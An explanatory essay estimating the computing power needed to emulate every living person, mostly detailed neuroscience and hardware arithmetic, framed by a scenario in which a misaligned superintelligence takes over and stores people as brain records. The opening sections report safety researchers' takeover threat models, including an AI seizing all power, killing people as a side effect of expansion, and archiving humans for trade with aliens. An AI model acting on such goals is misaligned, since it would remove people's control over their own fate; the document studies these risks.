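# The computing cost of running all of humanity as emulations, and why a superintelligence might never run them

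## The question and the terms it needs

Brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a mind into a computer. A scanner would record the structure of someone's brain in fine detail, and a program built from the recording would do what the brain does. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The idea comes up in discussions of advanced AI because an AI that took control of the world might be able to scan people and have some reason to keep the scans.

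Such an AI could also gain an enormous amount of computing power. If it captured most of the Sun's light, it could perhaps run all 8.3 billion living people on a negligible share of its hardware. Yet it might keep its scans of them for billions of years and never run one. The two questions are how much computing power it would take to run everyone, and why an AI that could easily do so might not.

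### Storing a person and running one

An *emulation* is a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), uses a stricter definition. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them by implementing the same internal dynamics, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A chatbot trained on a dead man's letters might write convincing replies, but under this definition it would be at most a simulation of him. The strict definition suits neuroscientists, who want to know how brains work. The looser one is more useful for estimating the computing power needed, since an AI with no interest in neuroscience could drop any detail that makes no difference to the person.

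Emulating humanity also means emulating particular people, which requires data from each of them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, with many of her settings starting out as averages across all of them. Emma would be an emulated human brain but not an emulation of any particular person, so running 8.3 billion copies of her would not be the same as running humanity.

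A *brain record* is enough stored information to build an emulation of one person, whether or not anyone ever runs it. The *archive* is the whole collection of brain records, stored but not running. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes instant uploading, where the copy starts at once, from delayed uploading, where someone scans the brain now and activates the copy later. He also lists reconstructive uploading, which would rebuild a mind from whatever records exist. A lifetime of emails and video would count as a brain record only if it were enough to rebuild the person, which seems doubtful.

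An article on interstellar travel at Centauri Dreams (2014) makes the same distinction in passing, between running an uploaded mind as a simulation and simply storing it. A stored record doesn't change, so the person has no thoughts and no time passes for them, whether the record is kept for a week or a billion years. To run the person, a computer has to calculate each state of the brain from the one before, many times for each second of experience. Every step takes energy and occupies hardware that could be doing something else. An archive needs most of its resources at the start, for the scans and the storage, whereas running people uses more resources for as long as they run. An AI could therefore decide, without contradicting itself, that the archive is worth having but that running the people in it is not worthwhile.

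### Why an AI might keep brain records

A *misaligned superintelligence* is an AI that is far more capable than people and has goals its makers did not intend. Those goals might be unrelated to people rather than hostile to them, in which case people would matter to it mainly because they occupy useful land.

*Takeover* means that misaligned AI seizes effectively all power on Earth. This is close to the definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt excludes cases where AIs acquire their power from humans through deals that the AIs largely honour, and cases where digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. The second exclusion means that after a takeover no emulated person owns any hardware or can insist on being switched on, so the AI alone decides whether to run the archive.

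Greenblatt expects that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. An AI would also need a motive to archive people, and he gives two that might suffice. It might care slightly about the people who already exist, or others, such as aliens it meets much later, might give it something in return for preserving them. The exchange could even be an acausal trade, in which two parties who never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do likewise. Greenblatt says that leaving Earth intact would take the most resources, keeping human bodies alive in some kind of shelter would take fewer, and keeping people only as uploads would take the fewest. An AI with a very faint motive might therefore keep people only as uploads.

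Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* offers a more practical motive: people may be worth more to an AI than the atoms they are made of, for example as inhabitants of simulated histories that it runs to investigate why nobody has yet found signs of aliens. Unlike the other motives, this one would require the AI to run people, or at least something like them, and not just store a record of them. Whether a misaligned AI would have any of these motives is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* answers, "Not in the way that matters."

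The idea of humanity as files on a disk came up in a public argument in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, had published its plan for public messaging, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. In it, Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote that MIRI aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development, because misaligned systems smarter than humans would kill everyone. Greenblatt objected in the comments that even if AI took over, it probably would not kill literally everyone.

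Another commenter in the discussion under the MIRI post thought that the two sides were imagining different outcomes when they granted that an AI might be a bit nice. Some imagined a violent coup, after which the survivors live fairly normal lives on Earth. Others, perhaps including people at MIRI, imagined that the AI had saved some human brain states on a hard drive to trade with more competent aliens. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already spoken of being "stored and sold to aliens a billion years later", a remark Greenblatt quoted in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* thread.

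The commenter who described the hard drive didn't think it was a very natural place to stop. They argued that, with the resources of many galaxies available, the extra resources needed to keep people physically alive rather than as saved copies are about zero, so a preference strong enough to save brain states should be strong enough to let people live. This is the strongest form of the puzzle of the unrun archive. It assumes that something requiring almost no resources will probably happen, which needs a separate argument.

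By contrast, a commenter from MIRI put about half their probability on the AI storing no brain states for the long term. If it did store them for trade, the commenter gave less than a 1% chance that it would meet aliens who wanted to trade and that the trade would lead to a flourishing human civilization. These are one person's guesses, with no model behind them. The chance that the stored people would be run at all could be higher than the second figure, since a buyer might run them in conditions that nobody would call flourishing.

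Whether the people in an archive count as dead depends on the definition of death, which doesn't affect the computing power needed to run them. The same commenter distinguished being biologically alive from being "information-theoretically revivable", meaning that enough information survives to rebuild the person. People in an archive are only the latter, and the commenter was willing to call that outcome AI killing everyone. In his notes, Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection, so he could count one person as dead but not another who was scanned on the same day.

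### Units of computation and speed

The usual measure of computing speed is *FLOP/s*, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. Someone who does one of these every ten seconds with a pencil works at 0.1 FLOP/s. A machine that runs at a trillion FLOP/s does in one second what would take that person more than 300,000 years. The measure is imperfect for brains, because a computer must also hold the brain's state in memory and move signals around. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips are now the main bottlenecks in brain simulation. But most published estimates use FLOP/s, and it lets us compare the computing a brain needs with the output of a star's worth of computers.

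The numbers are so large that people compare them by *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of a hundred, and a trillion (10^12) is twelve orders of magnitude above one. Going from one person to 8.3 billion multiplies the computation needed by just under ten orders of magnitude. Counting this way also shows how wrong an estimate can be without changing the conclusion. If the supply of computation appeared to exceed the need by fifteen orders of magnitude, but the estimate of the need was a thousand times too low, the supply would still exceed the need by twelve.

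An emulation runs in *real time* when one second of computing gives the emulated person one second of experience. Brain models often run much slower. Bradley and Saad cite a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, with about 68 billion neurons. It ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled, so one second in the model took ten minutes to compute. Running an emulation slowly reduces the computing speed it needs, but not the number of operations behind each second of experience.

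### The assumption that emulation is possible

Any cost estimate assumes that a faithful emulation is possible. Chalmers assumes this too, on the grounds that if a computer can calculate what each component of the brain does, a program can in principle duplicate all the components and so behave as the whole brain would. Anyone who thinks that neurons do something no algorithm can reproduce will reject this. Biological theorists of consciousness, who hold that only living tissue can be conscious, may grant that the program would behave like the person but deny that it would experience anything. Others have practical doubts. Bradley and Saad write that fine-grained emulations of the human brain may not be feasible for decades, if ever.

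Chalmers leans towards thinking that an emulation would be conscious. He is much less sure that it would be the same person as the original, and says he would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed his brain to copy it. These doubts greatly affect how much running the archive would be worth to the people in it, but hardly affect how much computing it would take, which is the same whether or not the emulations are conscious.

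Present technology is very far from any of this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce some of its basic behaviours. Models based on a full wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain predict how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. The largest piece of human brain tissue mapped down to individual synapses, the connections between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. No laboratory has recorded the activity of a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal. This gap would be a serious objection to a forecast about the next few years, but it is a weaker objection to a scenario that supposes an AI far more capable than the whole field, with unlimited time to finish the research.

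### The quantities that decide the matter

The computing speed needed to run everyone is a product of a few numbers:

total FLOP/s = N × (b + e) × r

N is the number of people, and b is the computing power needed to run one brain in real time. Published estimates of b differ by many orders of magnitude, largely because they are based on different levels of biological detail. The computing power needed per person for everything outside the brain is e, which includes a simulated body and a share of the surroundings. That share is smaller if many people live in the same simulated city. The last factor, r, is the average running speed relative to real time. It equals 1 if everyone runs continuously in real time, and one half if everyone runs at half speed, or at full speed half the time.

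That total means little until it is compared with the computing power available. An AI that has just taken over has the data centres that humans built and the power stations that feed them, but it would have vastly more after spending long enough building solar collectors around the Sun. It could therefore have far too little computing power to run the archive in its first year and run the same archive easily later on. A calculation that uses only the later supply leaves out any decision the AI takes before then, including whether to make the scans at all.

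The last quantity is the marginal benefit to the AI, by its own goals, of running one more person for a little longer. Economists would compare this with the opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same hardware. If running people does nothing for the AI's goals, any use that serves those goals is better, however small the share of hardware involved. If running people serves those goals even slightly, the size of the share and the date both matter.

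## Computation needed to simulate one brain in biological detail

The simplest way to estimate b, the computing power that one brain needs, is to count the brain's parts and suppose that a computer updates every one of them many times a second. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that reach other neurons through synapses. A computer can't follow this continuously, so it divides time into short steps and works out the new state of every neuron and synapse from the old one. Synapses vastly outnumber neurons, so a first estimate only has to count synapse updates:

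FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × updates per second × operations per update

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 170 trillion synapses, or roughly 2,000 per neuron. The number of updates depends on the fastest process that matters. As Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) noted in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the field, the channels that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane open in about 0.1 milliseconds, which suggests 10,000 updates a second. The last number depends on the equations. For a fairly simple model of a synapse, with three quantities that change over time, one update takes about eight operations. So:

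86 billion × 2,000 × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

That is about eight times the speed of El Capitan, a supercomputer that runs at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The neuron count is the most certain of the four numbers. Reliable synapse counts for whole brains are hard to get, and Sandberg and Bostrom used 10^15, about six times the number used here. A time step of one millisecond would cut the total tenfold, but it could blur the exact timing of spikes, which some forms of learning seem to depend on. Estimates of operations per update vary much more, because they depend on how much biology the model includes.

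### The levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. The first three levels don't represent individual neurons. Level 3 models only the average activity of groups of neurons, and would take about 10^15 FLOP/s. Fiala thought capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4, where each neuron has its own place in the network.

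| Level | What it adds | Number of things to update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, their spikes, and synapses whose state changes | 10^15 synapses | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10^15 compartments, with 10 variables each | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^18 | 10^25 |
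| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10^19 | 10^26 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | The different forms that groups of proteins take | 10^20 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those groups are | 10^21 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10^25 | 10^43 |

Levels 4 to 6 are the central cases. At level 4, a neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the sum crosses a threshold. Level 5 divides the neuron into compartments, short stretches of its branches that each have their own voltage, so two signals arriving on the same branch can have a different effect from two arriving far apart. This takes ten thousand times as much computation as level 4. Level 6 adds the chemistry inside each compartment, including the substances that carry signals across synapses. It takes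 a thousand times as much computation as level 5, partly because it tracks a hundred substances and partly because the roadmap uses ten times as many compartments.

These numbers are rough, and some contain errors. The entries for level 4 (10^15 synapses, 10 operations, 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 in the roadmap. An appendix gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a brain of 10^15 compartments, each running a standard set of equations at 1,200 operations per second. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the same equations take 1,200 operations per *millisecond*, which would make the total a thousand times larger. Sandberg and Bostrom called their estimates "quite debatable" but didn't need exact figures, because they wanted to forecast when emulation would become affordable. At the rate computers were then improving, a tenfold error moved that date by only about five years.

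### The 2025 scenarios

Zanichelli and colleagues took a narrower approach and counted the operations in two specific models. The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are single points that accumulate incoming current, slowly lose it, and fire and reset at a threshold. Each neuron takes between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond. The model's synapses have a fixed strength and produce a current that rises and then fades.

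The more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments and uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to track the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane of each. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which firing uses up a synapse's limited supply of transmitter, which then recovers. A neuron can have thousands of branches, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations to capture how signals in the branches affect the cell body.

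The data published with the 2025 report put the cost of the complex model at 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron and 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse. For the whole brain:

neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
total ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Simulating a single neuron takes more than forty times as much computation as simulating a single synapse, yet synapses account for 98% of the total because there are so many more of them. Adding detail to neurons therefore raises the total much less than adding detail to synapses. Going from 5 compartments per neuron to 500 would multiply the computation for neurons by a hundred, but would only roughly triple the total, to about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Making each synapse a hundred times more complex would raise the total almost a hundredfold.

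The 2025 total is close to the 2008 figure for level 4 and about 700 times lower than the one for level 5, even though the Hodgkin-Huxley equations belong to level 5. The gap with level 5 is mostly due to how finely each estimate divides the neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom gave each neuron about as many compartments as it has synapses, around 10,000, with roughly a thousand operations per compartment at every time step. The 2025 model has five compartments per neuron and treats the synapses separately with much simpler equations. Its lower total comes from these simplifications and doesn't show that the extra detail is unnecessary.

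Zanichelli and colleagues say that 1.4 × 10^19 is not an upper bound. Neither scenario includes glia, the non-neuronal cells that support neurons and may affect signalling, or neuromodulators such as dopamine, which change how whole circuits respond. Neither includes long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built this way could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that such an emulation would probably be a severely confused mind, like a patient with amnesia who soon forgets each conversation. It would hardly count as an emulation of the original person, except perhaps for a few minutes.

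Adding long-term learning need not take much more computation, since the changes mostly unfold over minutes, hours or days, and a computer could update them far less often than the signals. A small multiple of 1.4 × 10^19 seems a reasonable guess. The exception would be a learning rule that depends on fast chemistry inside every synapse, because that would add to the part of the simulation that already takes 98% of the computation.

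### Why memory limits the simulation more than arithmetic

To update a synapse, a chip has to read its current state from memory, do about eight operations and write the new state back. If the state takes 16 bytes, enough for four 32-bit numbers, reading 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second means moving about 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip often used as a yardstick, does about 67 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. Its advertised speeds are much higher, but they are for multiplying large, dense matrices, and brain models can rarely take advantage of them. The chip reads about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory. At these rates, about 200,000 H100s could do the arithmetic for one brain in real time, but reading the data fast enough would take about 9 million. Reusing data already on the chip would reduce that number, but even a tenfold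 saving would leave it at 900,000.

For decades, memory speed has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak arithmetic speed of computers grows about threefold every two years, while the speed at which they can read memory grows 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips grows 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to factors of about 59,000, 110 and 29. The links matter because a brain model is far too large for one chip, and a neuron on one chip sends spikes to neurons on many others. At high simulation speeds, the delay on each message also becomes a problem, because every chip has to finish a time step and receive the spikes it needs before it can safely start the next.

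Much of this burden comes from updating every synapse at every step, whether or not a signal has arrived, and event-driven simulation avoids most of those updates. The rest comes from the design of present chips, which keep most of their memory away from the circuits that do the arithmetic. An AI that built hardware for emulations could put the memory next to those circuits. For a superintelligence with time to do this, the operation count is probably a better guide to the computing cost than the number of H100s. The number of H100s would matter more in the first months after a takeover, when it would have only the chips people had already made.

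### The largest simulations so far

Nobody has simulated a whole human brain, even at the level of detail in the complex 2025 scenario. The largest simulations have either detailed neurons or as many neurons as a human brain, but not both. The sizes below come from *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the newest of the three simulations.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
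|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 computers | about 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | about 1/120 of real time |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 computers | about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

The mouse simulation, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, is the one with detailed neurons. It has less than 1/9,000 as many neurons as a human brain and covers only the cortex, the brain's outer layer, without the deeper structures that an animal needs to move or stay awake. Its wiring can't be copied from a particular mouse, because the largest map of a mouse brain that shows individual synapses covers one cubic millimetre.

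The Digital Brain has about as many neurons as a human brain, but it models each one much more simply and has less than a third of the synapses in the 2025 scenario. One second of brain activity took about two minutes to compute. If speed kept rising in proportion to the number of chips, running it in real time would take about 1.7 million chips. Zanichelli and colleagues describe human-scale runs of this kind as feasibility tests. They also report that models in general still largely leave out neuromodulators, and that researchers do not yet routinely connect models to a body and an environment to check how they behave.

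CerebroSim, published in September 2026, has about twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain. Feng and colleagues built it from MRI scans, which divide the brain into small blocks. They estimated the number of neurons in each block from the volume of grey matter, and the strength of the connections between blocks from scans that trace the brain's larger fibres. The 16 billion neurons of the cortex are spread over 18,432 blocks, or about 870,000 per block. The scans don't show which individual neurons are connected, so the program sets those connections at random within the limits of the scan data and draws their strengths and delays from bell curves. CerebroSim therefore contains nobody's memories if, as most neuroscientists believe, memories lie in the pattern and strength of individual synapses.

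The random wiring also makes the simulation easier to run. Instead of storing every synapse, CerebroSim can recreate a neuron's connections from a random seed each time the neuron fires. In a test on 144 computers, this and a more compact index cut the memory needed to 21.8% of the original amount. Eugene Izhikevich used a similar method in 2005 to simulate 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, taking 50 days per simulated second. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that models built this way are badly suited to emulation. A real person's synapses can't be regenerated from a random seed, so a computer would have to store them.

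CerebroSim uses simple integrate-and-fire neurons, with random background input in place of everything else that might affect them. Its synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues judged the evidence about learning too limited to set the necessary parameters across a whole brain. To check the simulation against real brains, they compared a normal version with one meant to imitate epilepsy, using the spikes of 5,638 neurons in an area that handles touch, and found steadier firing in the normal one. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of simulations like theirs and the signals that brain scanners record. The simulation has no body and does no task, so it produces no behaviour to compare with a person's.

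The main stage of the run took just under 50 minutes of computation. Feng and colleagues don't say how much brain activity this covered, so its speed can't be compared with real time. Their other results are consistent with the argument about memory and data transfer. The computers they used have a combined peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the simulation sustained about 1.1% of that (calculated here from their figures). The messages carrying spikes averaged 357 bytes, while the network works best with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending them one at a time would have used only about 4.4% of its capacity. Much of the team's work went into bundling messages and sending them while the processors were busy with something else.

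This is a reason for caution about one of the more optimistic comparisons in the 2025 report. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that the largest AI clusters could simulate a human brain in their complex scenario. One such cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 100,000 H100s and a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, about seven times the operation count for one brain. But at 1.1% of peak, Colossus would run the simulation about thirteen times slower than real time. The percentage could be much higher or lower for a different machine and model, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that actual speeds may differ from those implied by the operation counts.

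A 2006 simulation gives another check on the formula. A team used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer to simulate 22 million neurons of six compartments each, with 11 billion synapses. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the machine had a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s and needed 5,942 seconds for each second of brain activity. That is enough machine time for about 6 million operations per synapse per simulated second, against 80,000 in the 2025 count. At the same rate, a human brain with 170 trillion synapses would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. Processor idle time accounts for some of the difference, and a better program could recover much of it. Still, hardware estimates should allow for one or two orders of magnitude above the operation count until someone shows how to avoid that overhead.

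### Why the required level of detail is unknown

None of these simulations shows whether the 2025 scenario has enough detail or far more than it needs. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", and the reason is still that nobody knows which biological details an emulation can leave out.

The computation needed depends on the level at which the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*. A system has scale separation when its large-scale behaviour depends on its small-scale behaviour only through a few summary quantities. For example, a program written for an old computer runs correctly on an emulator that doesn't model the currents in the original chips, because the program's behaviour depends only on whether each bit is 0 or 1. Turbulent water lacks this separation, since small eddies affect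 large ones, and a simulation that leaves them out gets the flow wrong. If the brain has a clean separation at the level of synapses, a few numbers could replace all the chemistry inside each synapse. If the separation is only at the level of molecules, emulation could require more than 10^25 FLOP/s. If there is no separation at any level that a computer can handle, emulation is impossible in practice.

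Simulating every atom would avoid the question, but it seems out of reach. Such simulations usually cover billionths of a second or less, and at most a few millionths on the best hardware, while the channels in a neuron's membrane can take thousands of times longer to operate. Zanichelli and colleagues consider atomic simulation unrealistic even for a single neuron, and expect it to help mainly by supplying accurate numbers for simpler models.

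An informal poll at the 2007 workshop found a rough consensus that emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. The poll was a small survey of opinion and is nearly twenty years old, but later work has not established which level is needed.

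There is some evidence that the details matter. A neuron's shape affects when it fires, and parts of its branches can process signals on their own. About 200 chemical species take part in strengthening and weakening synapses. Sedatives, antidepressants and lack of sleep change how people think, feel or learn, and they act through chemistry that level 4 mostly leaves out. But an emulation may not have to track every molecule. The model might represent a sedative as one number for each type of neuron, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that much of the chemistry in synapses may consist of parallel ways of doing the same few jobs.

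Simpler models can also do surprisingly well. In 2003 Izhikevich published a model that reproduces neurons' firing patterns without representing the channels that produce them. In his own comparison, it reproduced 21 features of real neurons using 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin-Huxley equations reproduced 19 using 1,200, about 90 times as many. But the comparison covered only single neurons over short periods, so a model that did well in it could still be wrong about how a network of neurons learns over a year.

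### How small animals could settle it

A direct test would start with the most detailed model anyone could build and remove details one at a time until something noticeable went wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed this in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a version of it for the roundworm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. These brains are small enough for a laboratory to map completely, and a single modern chip can simulate the worm's or the fly's.

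The data would all have to come from one animal. Researchers would first record as many of its neurons as possible while it behaved, and would use light to switch particular neurons on and off to see how the others responded. Recording alone isn't enough, because many different settings of a model can reproduce the same recordings. They would then preserve the brain and map its synapses, along with the molecules that distinguish one type of synapse from another. From these data they could build several models of the brain, such as one with point neurons, one with compartments, and one with added chemistry, and test each model's predictions against recordings they had not used to build it.

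ZAPBench, an existing test, does part of this for the larval zebrafish. A model is given 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and has to predict the next 30 seconds. It can't be expected to match the recording exactly, because brains are noisy and even the same animal doesn't respond in exactly the same way twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting errors smaller than that natural variation. Another proposal is to put the model in a simulated body and test whether anyone can tell its behaviour from the animal's, for instance when a fly dodges a threat.

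For emulating particular people, the most useful version of the experiment would test for individuality. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical member of its species from one that resembles a particular brain more than any other. Researchers could train genetically similar flies to prefer different smells, scan them, and check whether each emulation had its own fly's preference. They could then teach the emulations something new and compare them with living flies taught the same thing. If emulations built from point neurons passed both tests, the case for levels 5 and 6 would be much weaker. If they remembered the old smells but learned the new ones wrongly, the missing detail would probably be in the rules for how synapses change.

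The Allen Institute in Seattle reported in May 2026 that scientists expected full emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish brains in three to eight years, and of the human brain in a few decades. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* likewise says that the first emulations of simple animals could arrive within years. Both forecasts draw on people who worked on the 2025 report, so they aren't independent.

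Even a clear result in flies would not fully answer the question for people. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more complex shapes, so compartments might matter more in human brains than in flies. Flies also can't be used to test whether a model preserves the memory of a conversation. A mouse, with about 70 million neurons, would be the natural next test. An AI with records of billions of people could also test its models on human brains directly. Its first emulations might need more detail than later ones, since it could include anything that might matter and find out afterwards what it could drop.

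## How much cheaper an optimised emulation could be

The brute-force figure of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for one brain includes a lot of unnecessary computation. A program that skipped it but still simulated every neuron could probably run a person in real time on about 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even after adding the learning that the original figure leaves out. Going much lower probably means no longer simulating most of the biology and instead training a smaller program to imitate the person, and it is much less clear that the result would still be that person.

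### Updating synapses only when a signal arrives

Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, while the brute-force program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. In more than 99.9% of those updates, no signal has arrived. *Event-driven simulation* updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation methods, gives the least work that any program must do if it delivers every spike:

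deliveries per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × average firing rate

With 170 trillion synapses and one spike a second, that is 1.7 × 10^14 deliveries.

The program can skip the quiet periods because a synapse changes predictably during them. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, a synapse's variables return exponentially to their resting values, and an exact formula gives their values at any later time. This is like calculating ten years of compound interest in one step instead of day by day. Each update takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but if neurons fire once a second on average, the program does one update a second instead of 10,000. The work per synapse falls from 80,000 FLOP/s to 100, a factor of 800. If neurons fire three times a second on average, the factor is about 270.

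The simulation as a whole gains much less. A neuron's voltage keeps changing between spikes, so the program still has to update every compartment of every neuron at every step:

synapses: 170 trillion × 100 ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s
neurons, as before: 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
total ≈ 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

This is about 1/44 of the brute-force total. Simulating the neurons took 2% of the brute-force computation but makes up almost all of what remains, so reducing the synapse computation further would hardly lower the total.

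Real machines lose some of the saving. Each spike goes to about 2,000 synapses scattered across memory, and scattered reads slow graphics chips down, perhaps threefold. The chips also have to send each other spikes, and nobody has measured how much that slows an event-driven program on tens of thousands of chips. Feng and colleagues reduced the delay by using the time signals take to travel in a brain, which averages about 76 time steps in their model. A computer can send a spike early, and the receiving computer can hold it until it is due. Together with bundling the messages, this made their simulation 59% to 262% faster than standard communication methods did. A realistic range for the overall saving is 10 to 50 times, and the lower end is easier to defend.

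### Lower precision and fewer synapses

Computers usually store a decimal number in 32 bits. Half precision uses 16, which leaves about three significant digits. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second at half precision as at 32 bits, so people usually count the switch as halving the computing power needed, although the number of operations stays the same.

Three digits of precision are enough for most of a synapse's state but not for learning, which adds up many tiny changes. If a synapse has a strength of 1 and each experience adds 0.0001, half precision rounds every change away, so the synapse is unchanged even after a thousand experiences. An emulation that stored everything in half precision might talk normally but be unable to learn gradually. The variables that track learning probably have to stay at 32 bits.

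Pruning would remove synapses and so lose information about the person, whereas event-driven simulation only changes when the computer does its arithmetic. A brain has a few very strong synapses and many weak ones, and dropping the weakest 50% to 90% might cut the memory needed by a factor of 2 to 10. Nobody has validated this in a biologically detailed model of a whole brain. Thousands of weak synapses could matter together even if none matters alone, and some might have grown stronger later as the person learned.

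### Adding learning and counting the chips

A reasonable allowance for long-term learning is to double the brute-force total, to about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. With an event-driven saving of 25, near the middle of the range, and half precision:

3 × 10^19 ÷ 25 ÷ 2 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s

A 50-fold saving instead of a 25-fold one gives 3 × 10^17. A 10-fold saving gives 1.5 × 10^18, which is roughly 10^18 given how uncertain the inputs are.

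The range assumes that event-driven methods also reduce the computation needed for learning, but calcium could be an exception. In some models, the calcium concentration inside a synapse determines whether the synapse strengthens or weakens, and the concentration rises within about a millisecond. If one update takes ten operations, updating calcium in every synapse 100 times a second would take 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and 1,000 times a second would take 1.7 × 10^18, more than everything else combined (both figures calculated here). So the range depends on calcium not needing updates that often.

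About 9,000 H100s can supply 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s at full precision, but storing the emulation takes more chips. Memory speed is no longer the main problem, since the program leaves most synapses alone at any moment, but the machine still has to store every synapse's state. Learning doubles that state from 16 bytes per synapse to 32, or 5.4 petabytes for the brain (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Half precision reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes, which still requires more than 40,000 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

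| Case | Event-driven saving | Pruning | FLOP/s | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 10 times | none | about 10^18 | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 |
| Central | 25 times | moderate | 6 × 10^17 | 2 petabytes | 20,000 |
| Optimistic | 50 times | heavy | 3 × 10^17 | 1 petabyte | 10,000 |

Memory use could exceed even the pessimistic case, since keeping the learning variables at 32 bits would raise it to about 4.5 petabytes, or some 56,000 chips. The lower two rows depend on pruning, the least tested of the savings. At a rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, the central case would cost $40,000 an hour.

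### Hardware built for emulation

These chip counts are high partly because the H100 is poorly suited to the job, with a lot of arithmetic capacity and little memory. An event-driven program could keep many of its synapses in slower, cheaper memory. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that ran CerebroSim, has 22,680 computers, each with 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. About 6,100 of them could hold 3.5 petabytes, and the whole machine could hold three emulations (calculated here), though it could not necessarily run them in real time.

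Chips designed for emulation could reduce the resources needed even further. Some experimental chips have analogue circuits whose currents follow roughly the same equations as a neuron's, so the circuit doesn't have to calculate the voltage step by step. That could remove most of the 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s needed to simulate the neurons, and FLOP/s would no longer be a good measure of the resources required. But analogue parts vary slightly from one to the next, which makes it harder to reproduce one particular brain. There is no well-tested figure for the reduction at human scale.

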